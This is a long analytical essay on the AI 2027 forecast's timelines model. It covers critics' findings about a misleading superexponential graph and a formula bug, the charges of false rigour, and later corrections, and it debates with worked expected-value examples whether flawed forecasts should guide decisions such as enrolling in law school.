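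When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that it could easily widen it instead. If progress is fast, the remaining possible dates are close together. If it is slow, more of the forecast falls in years when computing power and staff are growing slowly, so small differences in the inputs produce large differences in the date.

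Kokotajlo had also said he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if good studies had measured it every six months. The uplift method the project added in mid-2026 needs such measurements, and in December he had still been waiting for a usable trend.

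## How the model was presented to the public

Few readers of AI 2027 looked at the parameters that critics disputed. Many more saw a graph in a sidenote titled "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". The graph showed METR's measurements of past AIs and a curve rising from them towards the superhuman coder, but the model had not produced that curve.

### The faults in the graph

The graph showed 80% time horizons on a logarithmic scale. titotal noticed that it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. It also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest AIs in METR's data. The team told him that those models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. He asked why GPT-3's two-second horizon was meaningless when the graph included GPT-3.5 at eight seconds, and pointed out that adding the missing points made the curve look worse.

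According to the graph's caption, each doubling of the horizon gets 15% easier, but the model's superexponential runs used 10%. The curve did not match the caption either. Titotal read off about a year and a half for the doubling from 8 to 16 seconds and about a year for the next, which is a third less. The graph had no label showing which of the two methods or whose inputs it represented, and he found no trace of it in the published code. Lifland confirmed to him that the curve was separate from the model and "meant to give a rough sense" of it.

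Versions of the graph then appeared on Scott Alexander's blog and Daniel Kokotajlo's Twitter account. One that Alexander posted showed 50% horizons under an 80% label until titotal pointed out the error. The timelines model does not forecast 50% horizons.

The AI Futures Project explained the 15% in its reply in late 2025. The team had drawn a simplified curve that would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the date in the story, with a required horizon close to Lifland's median. The curve left out the research speedup and used a larger shrink fraction as a crude substitute. The size of the substitution is reasonable. With Lifland's central inputs, going from 10% to 15% brings the superhuman coder forward by about nine months, roughly half as much as the published speedup does. But readers had no way of knowing that the figure in the caption was also meant to account for the research speedup.

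### A further bug in the curve

Well after titotal's critique, the project found that the curve's formula was wrong too. The team had meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the last, but the code applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so these steps soon become enormous. The table shows them for a horizon counted in seconds, and using another unit would change the exact steps but not the pattern.

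| Doubling of the logarithm | Change in the horizon | Ordinary doublings | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 seconds to 64 seconds | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 64 seconds to 68 minutes | 6 | 0.85 |
| Third | 68 minutes to 2.3 working years | 12 | 0.72 |

On average, an ordinary doubling in the second and third rows takes about 57% less time than one in the row before. Spread over the doublings in between, that is a reduction of about 17% per doubling at first and 9% later. The curve therefore sped up too much at short horizons and too little at long ones, which probably explains the uneven doublings that titotal had found.

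The formula in the code was a slightly different approximation again:

y = e^(0.395 · t^1.15)

Here t is time, and y increases linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. The project says this second discrepancy made little difference over the range of the graph. However, it makes y finite at every date. The public therefore saw a curve that never reaches infinity, even though reaching infinity at a finite date was the feature of the model's superexponential that critics found hardest to accept.

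To see how far the graph was from the model, the project collected simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story. It took as the central run the one with the smallest total distance from all the others on the logarithmic scale. The published curve was at the edge of the range. Its horizons were much higher than the central run's in 2025 but similar at the start of 2027. The corrected curve was still above the central run in 2025 but within the normal range.

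The project apologised for the bug and agreed that it should have either plotted a real run or said clearly that the curve was not one. Lifland had planned to plot a real run but ran out of time before the deadline. The project still thought titotal was overestimating the importance of the mistake, because the caption described how the curve worked and did not attribute it to the model. It also thought that most people who saw the graph on Twitter did not know there was a timelines model and would have taken the curve to show the pace of progress in the story, as the team intended.

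That defence is fair for the tweets but less convincing for the sidenote, which was titled as an explanation of the forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) defends most of the model in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, but he too disliked the 15% figure and the description of the curve as "our projection". He thought the graph mostly served its purpose of giving a rough idea.

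### Whether new results supported the forecast

When METR measured OpenAI's newest models in spring 2025, Alexander wrote that their time horizons "land on the faster curve we predicted", rather than on METR's seven-month trend. Kokotajlo was more careful, saying it was "way too early to call" but that the new data seemed consistent with AI 2027's "controversial superexponential prediction". titotal objected that because the model did not produce this curve, data that match it can't support the model, even if the authors call the evidence weak.

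The AI Futures Project replied that by using the wrong curve, "we understated our case." The published curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central run, so results that landed on the curve would have been well above the central run and looked like stronger evidence for short timelines.

Alexander had claimed that a prediction came true, but a measurement far above a model's central run can't count as a successful prediction in the way that a measurement on the line would. It suggests that progress is fast and that the central run was too slow. The direction is right if the question is only whether AI was improving faster than the central run implied.

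The shape of the curve is a separate matter. Two months after a start at 15 minutes, the model's central inputs without any research speedup give these 80% horizons:

| Growth | Horizon after two months |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 18.3 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 20.4 minutes |
| Superexponential, first doubling 4.5 months | 20.2 minutes |

At this stage the superexponential curve is slightly below the exponential one, and it catches up only at the end of the first doubling. METR's error bars are too large for any result that early to favour one over the other. A large jump could count against the seven-month trend, which was the comparison Alexander made, but it could not support the superexponential part of Kokotajlo's claim. The project later conceded most of this, calling the results minor evidence, mainly about the speed of doubling.

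The claim to have understated the case also covers only 2025. For earlier years, the graph may have made the model's fit look better than it was. With the original research speedup, the model's superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. Readers who thought the fit was good were judging a different curve, on a graph that left out the two most awkward data points.

### The charge of false rigour

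The graph was, in titotal's view, one of several features that made AI 2027 look more rigorous than it was. The site offered five appendices of "detailed research supporting these predictions", simulation code and charts full of probability distributions, and it said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text. He suspected that this apparent rigour, combined with a gripping story, made AI 2027 go viral. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, and a YouTube video about it had millions of views by June. He thought a casual reader would assume that the dates came from solid extrapolation or from a good understanding of what drives AI progress, and he believed they came from neither.

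That spring, Johnson had argued that what the public reads should begin with the assumptions that tightly constrain a model, and that the modellers should publish tests showing how the result changes when they vary each assumption. A singularity that largely determined the median appeared only in a table, which he called "just not good science". He also complained that the presentation felt like advertising and that newspapers were discussing the speculation rather than the model.

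Lifland agreed that the superexponential assumption deserved more prominence and suggested putting it in the summary. He said he had not tried to hide it and that the sidenote mentioned it. Johnson replied that he was not accusing anyone of hiding things. He objected that the inputs came from intuition, so readers could not tell what they were based on, and good intentions did not fix that. He had a point, because readers cannot check an intuitive estimate as they can a calculation, so they have to trust the person who made it.

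nostalgebraist worried about readers who would see pages of numbers, feel unable to argue with "Serious Expert Research" and end up convinced by a document that had not really tried to convince them. Lifland sympathised, having had the same concern about other people's forecasts. He had tried to make clear how scrappy the model was, and asked what further caveats nostalgebraist would have wanted.

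The innovation writer Massimo Canducci makes the harshest version of the charge. In *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* (2025), he accuses the project of "mathiness", which he defines as using mathematical formalism to make speculative claims look credible. He attributes the term to unnamed cognitive scientists, but it is better known from economics, where Paul Romer used it in 2015 to criticise work on growth theory. His best example, which he takes from titotal, is the unexplained 10% shrink fraction.

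Much of the rest of the article is weaker. It says that AI 2027 failed to quantify its uncertainty, but the timelines forecast published 80% intervals, some of them running from 2025 to after 2050. It also credits titotal with a passage about hallucinations and energy supply that is not in his critique. Canducci repeats a calculation by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who gave each of eight conditions for the scenario a 5% chance and multiplied them to get 0.0000000039%. This assumes the conditions are independent, which is unlikely because fast AI progress would make several of them more probable at once. At 50% each, the same method gives 0.4%, a hundred million times higher. Because the result depends so heavily on eight guesses, it is open to the same charge of mathiness.

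### The caveats and the later edits

The AI Futures Project denied claiming to have the kind of evidence physicists have. It described the scenario on its front page as a best guess "informed by" trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and other sources. In a box on the same page, the authors said they had set themselves "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They warned in two later notes in the story that the uncertainty was growing. A popular YouTuber joked about the number of caveats.

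These caveats were mostly about the story. The project admits that the timelines forecast, which contained the equations and distributions, had no comparably explicit warning. A chart at the top showed three forecasts side by side, including FutureSearch's median of 2032, which may have suggested to some readers that reasonable people could get very different dates. The project also thought that people familiar with such forecasts would know they involve guesswork, but accepted that it might have done more for other readers, who made up most of the site's almost one million visitors.

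The forecast now opens with a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". In July 2025, the team corrected the position of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the website's graph. It later rewrote the sidenote, added real model runs to the graph, and noted both changes. Other edits clarify what "exponential" means in the model, how the RE-Bench fit relates to the forecasters' estimates, and that the forecasters had extended the current doubling time as a long-term trend. titotal had said that the write-up "straight up misrepresents" parts of the code. The team replied that these passages were unclear but did not misrepresent it. titotal's complaint about the graph seems justified whatever the intent, while the wording problems look more like haste.

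The project marks significant edits made to the forecast since titotal's critique, so they are easy to find. However, it added the revised model, dated May 2025, to the site in June without an announcement, and Lifland apologised for that.

### The year in the title

One critic on LessWrong found it odd to call the project AI 2027 when the forecasters gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. He argued that if those medians were right, the warning would lose credibility just before people needed it. He saw no reason to tell such a precise story about a year the forecasters did not expect.

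Lifland replied that every author of the scenario considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year. Each gave at least a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. That year had also been Kokotajlo's median when the project began. Lifland shared the worry about credibility, however, and thought that perhaps they should have moved the story later, despite the work involved. Another participant defended precise stories in general, arguing that their reasoning can be reused if the dates turn out wrong.

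It is legitimate to set a scenario in the most likely year, but that year is easy to misread when it is used as the title. Someone who gives a 20% chance to everything up to the end of 2027 thinks there is an 80% chance that the title is wrong. The model's most likely year was also the part of its output that reflected the evidence least. It barely moved when critics made the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter. The model therefore gave 2027 little independent support, but 2027 was not necessarily a bad guess, because the authors' own most likely years included judgement from outside the model.

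On 22 November 2025 the project added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings". It says that nobody knows exactly when artificial general intelligence will arrive, that 2027 was the authors' most likely year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Until then, the front page had explained the difference between the most likely year and the medians only in a footnote. Canducci notes that the authors first described the scenario as roughly a median guess and later as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He takes this as a sign of motivated reasoning, though co-authors who disagree about the date might well describe their shared scenario in different ways.

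### The dispute over tone

The critics' presentation also drew complaints. titotal called his essay "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models" and, near the start, described the forecast in bold as "pretty bad". Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique at length but thought titotal could have dropped the word "bad" without hiding his disagreement. He found the opening and conclusion much harsher than the analysis between them, and thought people who read only those parts would pick up titotal's attitude without learning his argument.

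Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the title of titotal's essay. He pointed out that many people read only the title, so it has to convey the main point. titotal had already discussed the details with the authors in private, and the essay was meant to tell a wider community that the model did not deserve its prestige. Nanda doubted that gentler language could have done that, although he did not particularly like the essay's overall framing. Mowshowitz agreed that the title was a good way to lower the model's status, but said he would have hoped for a different goal.

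Both sides were arguing about the impression a headline would give a large audience, and titotal's complaint about AI 2027 had also concerned public impressions. If it matters that AI 2027's charts gave casual readers too strong an impression, it also matters that the word "bad" might do the same. But the two cases differ in scale, and readers could recognise titotal's headline as an opinion. He had also let Lifland check the essay for factual errors before publication, and he thanked the authors for being open to criticism. Mowshowitz weakened his own complaint by listing the headlines of titotal's other posts while remarking that he was not saying titotal had an axe to grind.

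The economist Tyler Cowen shared the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and said it vindicated his long-standing call for traditional peer review. Mowshowitz thought this absurd, because a knowledgeable outsider had just critiqued the model in detail in public and the authors were fixing it. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. A reader replied under his post that review normally comes before publication for good reason, because most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before it was corrected. The reader added that journals, unlike forum exchanges, enforce useful habits such as conflict-of-interest statements and strict version control.

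The reader is right about the timing, and most people who saw the first graph will probably never see the corrected one. But a journal may not have caught the errors either. Hundreds of people had seen drafts of AI 2027, and the speedup bug remained until titotal ran the model backwards in his spare time.

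## Whether a weak model should guide decisions

By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had accepted several of the technical criticisms and moved its forecast later. It still thought people should take such models into account when planning their lives, but titotal had argued that they should not. He had seen people make major personal decisions because of AI 2027, which he objected to most. Fixing the code could not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what to do when no good model exists.

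### titotal's standard and Lifland's argument

As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have a strong conceptual basis or to fit existing data before anyone acts on its predictions. He thought the timelines model met neither condition. He doesn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he declined to offer his own because he expected it to be shaky too. He advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and avoiding actions that would do serious damage if the forecast behind them was wrong.

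The Effective Altruism Forum post *beware of non evidence based argumentation* sets a stricter standard for AI risk in general. It argues that interventions need the kind of evidence used in evidence-based policy, not opinions, intuitions or anecdotes, and it criticises arguments that rely on ad hoc predictive models. This standard would exclude almost any forecast of AGI, including a confident forecast that it is decades away, but people who adopt it still have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives.

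That problem is Lifland's starting point. His case, which he set out partly in June 2025 and more fully in the project's later reply, has four premises:

1. Some decisions turn out well or badly depending on when AGI arrives, so anyone who makes them is relying on a view about the date, stated or not.
2. The evidence cannot settle the date as firmly as physicists can settle many questions in physics, so every such view depends partly on judgement.
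3. An explicit model combined with judgement is usually better than judgement alone.
4. When forecasters publish a flawed model, other people can find its errors and build a better one.

He concludes that forecasters should publish their best models and that people should give those models some weight.

His example of such a decision is law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative in effect assumes it is far away, and one who avoids all such commitments because the future is uncertain in effect assumes it could be near.

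titotal can accept the first two premises and much of the fourth, since he thought some of the project's work would be useful to later researchers. He rejects the third. In his view, turning vague beliefs about AI into yearly forecasts mostly makes people overconfident, and leaves them unprepared when events turn out stranger than they imagined.

There is little evidence for the third premise so far. Lifland says his explicit models seem far superior to his earlier estimates, which were closer to pure intuition, but nobody can yet compare either with the actual date. He later judged that his adjusted forecast from April 2025 had held up better than his models' dates. This supports adjusting a model by judgement, but it does not show that the model improved on judgement alone.

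### Whether a flawed model is better than none

In June 2025 Lifland called the timelines model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. He wanted readers to see where the dates in AI 2027 came from and other forecasters to have something to build on.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that being the best forecast available does not make a forecast good. Lifland agreed that a forecast's absolute usefulness matters, but thought its relative usefulness mattered a good deal in deciding whether to publish it. That seems right about publishing, but the model may be the best forecast available and still be too weak to justify changing careers.

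Ben West, a co-author of METR's time horizon paper, asked which better model titotal had in mind. If no model met titotal's standard, West did not see how people should make decisions. He guessed that titotal would partly prefer a simple extrapolation of METR's trend, though titotal seemed to expect AGI much later than that trend implies.

The LessWrong commenter preferred METR's trend because METR had less room to adjust it to fit its intuitions. Another participant answered that it takes many further assumptions to get from an AI that completes year-long tasks on METR's scale to one that automates AI research. The same participant argued that time horizons would follow very different curves if they were measured on forecasting, writing or graphic design. A simple extrapolation therefore requires less judgement about parameters, but still a great deal about what the result means.

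The same commenter thought that AGI requires theoretical insights that nobody can schedule. He would use a distribution in which the chance of AGI arriving in the next year stays the same however long people have waited. At 5% a year, the median is about 13 and a half years away, and it is still that far away after each year without AGI. This model is very simple, but someone has to guess the 5%, and the commenter acknowledged that his premise was an intuitive judgement.

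Gregory Lewis, another participant in the forum discussion, thought West had misread titotal's conclusion. On Lewis's reading, titotal was arguing that the AI 2027 work should not persuade anyone who did not already agree with its authors, rather than that 2027 was slightly less plausible than they believed. Lewis added that people who want to rely on models should use a wide set of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and should give the AI 2027 model very little weight.

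Suppose someone gives the AI 2027 model a tenth of the weight, and the other models' average probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 5%. The corrections cut the AI 2027 model's figure from about 55% to about 30%, but the combined figure falls only from 10% to 7.5%. Using a wide set of models limits the effect of an error in any one of them, although someone still has to choose the models and the weights.

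The commenter JWS went further and argued that a bad formal model can be worse than no formal model. His first example was the economist Paul Samuelson, who he said had predicted that the Soviet Union would inevitably overtake the United States in national output. In the 1961 edition of his textbook, Samuelson put Soviet output at about half the American level and suggested that the Soviet Union might take the lead as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By the 1980 edition, he had moved those dates to 2002 and 2012. "Inevitably" is too strong, because Samuelson's dates depended on assumed growth rates, but the forecast was very wrong.

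The forecast was also very simple. An economy half the size of another catches up in 24 years if it grows about three percentage points a year faster. The example therefore counts at least as much against extending METR's trend as against the more elaborate AI 2027 model. It also doesn't show that people without a model did better, since many Western observers who had made no such calculation were also impressed by Soviet growth after Sputnik.

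JWS's second example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that politicians cited to support austerity. The paper reported average growth of −0.1% a year in advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national output. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin examined the working spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five of the 20 countries. They calculated a corrected average of 2.2%.

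JWS attributes the paper's loss of credibility to the Excel error, but that error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference between the published and corrected figures. Most of the difference came from missing years of data and an unusual weighting that gave one bad year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 years in Britain. Similarly, the coding error in the AI 2027 model explains only a third of the delay to Lifland's median.

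The case supports JWS's worry that a precise figure can persuade people when an openly stated hunch would not. But it also supports Lifland's fourth premise, because the spreadsheet error went unnoticed in public for three years, while critics who had the AI 2027 code from the start found serious faults within three months.

JWS also argued that people can make life decisions without a formal model. They can rely on their best explanation of the world, on common-sense rules that may contain the experience of many generations, or on methods designed for deep uncertainty. West replied that he had used "model" broadly, to include intuition. He claimed only that intuition has no special status, so people should compare it with AI 2027 and might find intuition better. This removes most of the disagreement between West and JWS, and returns the argument to Lifland's third premise.

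### A costly choice at 55% and at 30%

How much the correction from 55% to 30% matters depends on the decision. Take someone in 2025 who is considering a law degree that costs $200,000 in fees and lost earnings. Suppose the degree turns out to be worthless if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, and is otherwise worth an amount B. (This exaggerates the effect, since an AI that automates coding would not make lawyers redundant overnight.) If p is the chance of an arrival by then, the expected gain from enrolling is

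(1 − p) · B − $200,000

The degree breaks even when p = 1 − $200,000/B. The table shows the result for three invented values of B.

| Value of the degree (B) | Break-even chance | Expected gain at 55% | Expected gain at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 20% | −$87,500 | −$25,000 |
| $350,000 | 43% | −$42,500 | +$45,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 80% | +$250,000 | +$500,000 |

The correction changes the decision only in the middle row. The student should decline at either probability in the first row and enrol at either in the last. For a degree at this price, the model's error matters only if B is between about $286,000 and $444,000.

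The weight given to the model can matter more than the correction. Someone who follows Lewis and ends up with a combined chance of 10% before the correction and 7.5% after it should enrol in all three cases with either figure.

### Single probabilities and ranges

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, questioned whether the forecasters should have used single probabilities. He thought many of the faults titotal had found came from turning intuitive guesses into exact distributions. If a modeller wavers between 40 and 50 for some median and has no reason to prefer either, DiGiovanni would keep the whole range.

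This doesn't make every forecast equally good. DiGiovanni trusted his intuition enough to reject 2060 as an unreasonably late median for AGI. But he thought the range should widen as events become less like those forecasters have practiced on, because forecasters get so little feedback on their intuitions about such events. Good results on other questions don't show that forecasters can be equally precise about AGI.

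An 80% interval does not solve this problem, because it describes uncertainty about the arrival date within a single distribution, while DiGiovanni doubts the distribution itself. He would replace a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 with a range of chances, such as 10 to 50%.

Under his approach, a person holds a set P of probability distributions. Option A is better than option B if

EV_p(A) ≥ EV_p(B) for every p in P, and EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for at least one

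where EV_p is the expected value calculated with distribution p. If neither option is better in this sense, the expected consequences do not favour either, and the person has to choose on other grounds. With a range of 30 to 55%, the law student should decline the $250,000 degree and take the $1,000,000 one, but the rule gives no verdict on the $350,000 degree.

A LessWrong commenter defended the more cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Under this rule, a person would turn down the $350,000 degree, because enrolling has an expected loss of $42,500 at the unfavourable end of the range and declining costs nothing. The commenter still thought building a model was better than not building one, because a model can narrow the range.

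Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, defended exact probabilities. He thinks an ideal reasoner would have them and would choose whatever has the highest expected value. He thinks it is a separate and messier question whether people should imitate this in practice, but he expects that acting on best estimates usually leads to better results, provided people allow for errors in their models and for how bad the downside could be. He also argued that a range of probabilities wide enough to include every plausible belief would usually run from almost 0 to almost 1 and would leave people unable to choose.

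DiGiovanni denied that ranges have to be that wide, especially for decisions about someone's own life. He also denied that his rule favours doing nothing, saying it treats inaction as one more option to compare. He objects that picking an exact number is arbitrary when there is no reason to prefer it to its neighbours, but he does not claim that exact numbers lead to worse results.

The example of the $350,000 degree partly supports both DiGiovanni and Greenblatt. Enrolling has an expected gain of $10,000 if the best estimate is 40%, and an expected loss of $7,500 if it is 45%. DiGiovanni would point out that the decision depends on which estimate is used, yet nobody could justify one over the other. But near the break-even point, choosing wrongly costs little on average, which supports Greenblatt's case for acting on best estimates. Their disagreement matters much more when the range of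 estimates is wide and the stakes are high at both ends.

Lifland agreed with DiGiovanni that nobody can estimate the model's parameters precisely, but did not think this made the work less valuable. He thought its main value was a new framework for thinking about timelines. DiGiovanni also valued the framework, but thought giving ranges in the forecast would communicate its reasoning more openly.

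### Plans for both short and long timelines

The two sides disagree less about practical advice than about models. Lifland, posting as elifland, wrote that he basically agreed with titotal about robust plans, at least on one reading. He thinks that, with some exceptions, most people should avoid actions that would go badly wrong if AGI arrives late. The AI Futures Project gives the same advice and adds that a robust plan has to work if AGI arrives soon.

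The law student might have such a plan. Suppose it is possible to postpone the $350,000 degree until the start of 2028, at a cost of $20,000, and then to enrol only if no superhuman coder has arrived. The expected gain from waiting is

(1 − p) · $150,000 − $20,000

This is $47,500 at 55% and $85,000 at 30%, which in both cases is better than enrolling now or giving up. Waiting is the best of the three options for any chance between 10% and about 87%, so the student does not need to know whether the model's original or corrected figure is right.

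But the student does need to know that the chance is somewhere in that range. Lifland made this point about titotal's advice, which he thought was hard to follow without at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is. He noted that titotal had not said how likely he thought AGI was by 2030. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives it only about a 0.5% chance of arriving within five years. It could also mean taking seriously the much earlier dates that many people at AI companies expect. The student would enrol now under the first reading but might wait under the second.

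A robust plan may also be too expensive. If waiting costs $70,000 instead of $20,000, it is the best option only between 35% and about 53%. The student should enrol at once at 30% and give up on the degree at 55%, so the correction again changes the decision.

An Effective Altruism Forum essay by someone who works in AI governance argues that people in that field are often in this position. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects it in 30 years might first build expertise in industry or at a federal institution. A compromise between the two could do badly either way. The essay accepts titotal's technical criticisms but concludes that even rough evidence about timelines can be worth acting on, because staying in one's current job is also a bet.

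It also argues that far more people underreact to AI than overreact. It suggests that saving less for a few years or delaying having children is a reasonable hedge that does no permanent harm if AGI comes late. That is too optimistic about delaying children, since some people who wait will no longer be able to have them.

The essay argues that being unprepared could be much worse than preparing too early. If the difference is large enough, even a 5% chance of short timelines is sufficient reason to prepare. The argument then gives no reason to use the model in the decision, because the conclusion is the same whether the model's figure is 55% or 30%.

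Acting too early also has drawbacks. One participant in the forum discussion thought AI 2027 made a reasonable case for not dismissing AGI by 2027, but a much weaker one for moving a large share of resources into preparing for it. They also worried that others would use such forecasts to justify worsening relations between the United States and China, raising the risk of war. The essay grants that in governance a false alarm might do more harm than a late response, partly because people who raise false alarms lose credibility. If so, a policy adviser can't simply prepare for the earliest date, and a model that is wrong by 25 percentage points could lead to the wrong recommendation.
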